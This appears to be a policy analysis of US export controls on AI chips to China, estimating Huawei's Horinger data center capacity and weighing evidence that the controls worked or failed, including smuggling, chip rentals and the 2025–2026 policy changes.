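The difference in hardware is much larger than the difference in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat the buildings could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could use. They used Huawei's estimated chip sales to judge which chips were inside.

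They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B at Horinger. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, or 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Their range for Horinger runs from the equivalent of 36,000 H100s to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI, where Cottier and Bye work, also finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 is about 14 times the size of Horinger, so the gap in time is:

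14 ≈ 2^3.8

3.8 doublings × 7 months ≈ 27 months

The record in August 2024 was about 80,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly Horinger's size today. So one of China's largest sites is a little over two years behind the American frontier, while China's best models are probably less than one year behind. If compute alone decided who led, the two gaps should be closer in size. The comparison is a bit unfair to China, though, because its developers also use other sites and rent computers abroad.

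Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Feith told the Senate that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called the shortage a major constraint, and eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) found Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations that January. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, however, reports a Huawei executive's view that domestic chips had largely overcome the American restrictions. Both sides stand to gain if their claims are believed, since the developers would like to buy Nvidia's chips and Huawei sells competing ones.

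Even without export controls, Chinese companies would probably have had fewer chips than American ones because they were spending less on AI. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

### The case that the controls worked

The controls on chipmaking tools have the best record. AI Frontiers argues that if China's SMIC had been able to buy the most advanced lithography machines from 2019, it would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will instead produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of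 Nvidia's in 2026, and expects that share to fall to 2 percent in 2027.

Memory is one reason. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and China makes very little of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

11 × 9 ≈ 99

Huawei's output from domestic memory would then be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, its output could reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

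Huawei has also shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The controls may therefore have protected American companies from a competitor in foreign markets.

Supporters also argue that export controls hold China back more with each generation of models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs to train and that a leading model could require millions by 2030. China can build a cluster of 100,000 from permitted, domestic and smuggled chips, but it is unlikely to be able to build one of millions that way.

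Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Huawei's Horinger site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach about 5 million H100-equivalents by then, and Horinger will have fallen from 7 percent of the largest site's capacity to about 3 percent. But Huawei might build a bigger site elsewhere, and the American trend might not continue.

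### The case that they failed

China's models kept improving despite the export controls, as critics can point out. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls bought time but also pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips and more efficient methods. Huawei moved up parts of its chip schedule in 2026. Its output is still growing more slowly than Nvidia's, according to CFR's figures, so China is becoming more self-reliant but is not yet catching up.

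The controls also leaked badly. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by March 2026. A 910C contains two processors, so these sales required about 2.4 million:

907,000 × 2 + 600,000 ≈ 2.4 million

Huawei allegedly got more than two million processors from TSMC through front companies. If so, factories in Taiwan could have made most of the processors behind Huawei's apparent success, including many of those at Horinger. That would embarrass the officials who enforced the controls, but it would also weaken the claim that the controls taught China to make its own chips.

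Washington also allowed many AI chip sales to China. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. About 2.7 million of China's chips, or nearly 60 percent, would be ones that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules and sold legally. The projection excluded smuggled and rented chips.

Renting was another large gap in the 2022 rule. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, made deals for about $12 billion worth of the chips, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. American infrastructure also gives Chinese models a way to reach customers, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.

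American companies did lose sales. Nvidia's revenue from the H20 fell by $4 billion in a single quarter of 2025. But its total revenue from data-center computing fell by only 1 percent that quarter and was 50 percent higher than a year earlier, because other customers bought almost everything it could make.

AI Frontiers cites media reports suggesting that as many as 80 percent of China's AI chips were sitting unused, partly because badly run state companies had bought them. It raises the possibility that the controls encouraged such purchases by convincing Chinese leaders that AI chips mattered. The evidence is weak, but it illustrates why a count of chips is not a measure of useful computing power.

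### How the policy changed

Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had to resume sales to get China to restart its shipments of critical materials. By then Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying the H20.

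In December 2025, President Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200's processing score is 15,824, the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's. On January 13, 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

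Analysts who favored strict controls expected chip exports to add greatly to China's computing power. CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that sales at the maximum allowed would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026. IFP calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any, but less than four times as much if it allowed sales of the B30A, a newer Nvidia chip.

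These forecasts are about the effects of large sales, but there had been hardly any sales by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The delay was apparently not his choice, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

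The administration tightened other rules while it loosened those on direct sales. On May 31 BIS confirmed that suppliers need a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

The biggest change came in November, when BIS issued a rule on rented computing, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive. BIS said the Treasury Department and the NSC had written the rule. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

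Suppliers now need a license for chips in any data center, anywhere, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing power. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains that existing data centers have 90 days to comply and that recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. The unit is the processing score that BIS has used since 2022, so the limit in H100s is:

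12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758

Running at 40 percent of their advertised speed, 758 H100s could train GPT-3 in about 12 days, but they are less than a thousandth of Colossus 2. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that file reports.

Officials were also more open about their purpose than in 2022, when BIS talked mainly about weapons and surveillance. The text says the restrictions will make it harder for companies in countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models." SI stands for "Super Intelligence," the administration's new name for AI.

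Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect but did not resolve their dispute over chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A few days later, BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations on the Entity List. So at the end of 2026 a Chinese company might get a license to buy H200s while facing new obstacles to renting the same chips in Singapore.

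### What would stricter controls achieve?

Rhodium Group compared two policies that Washington might adopt next. Under the first, Chinese companies would rent computing power through large American cloud companies. Under the second, the government would crack down on smuggling and renting and withdraw the H200 licenses. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use:

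| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip industry grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls produce a larger lead in every column. But opponents argue that strict controls make China's chip industry grow quickly, and that selling China computing power slows that growth. If they are completely right, the choice is between managed access with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth, and the American lead in 2030 is fivefold either way. Strict controls would still give a larger lead in 2027, which matters a great deal to people who think the next few years will be decisive. The figures for chipmaking tools suggest that China's growth depends at least as much on the machines it can get as on how badly it wants the chips.

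### What the planners missed

The mistakes Biden officials have admitted mostly concern politics and supply chains. Jake Sullivan has said that they were too slow to deal with rare earths, and that their Situation Room exercise did not consider that the United States might reverse its own controls. In December 2025, Trump agreed to sell China a chip with a performance score more than three times the limit those officials had set.
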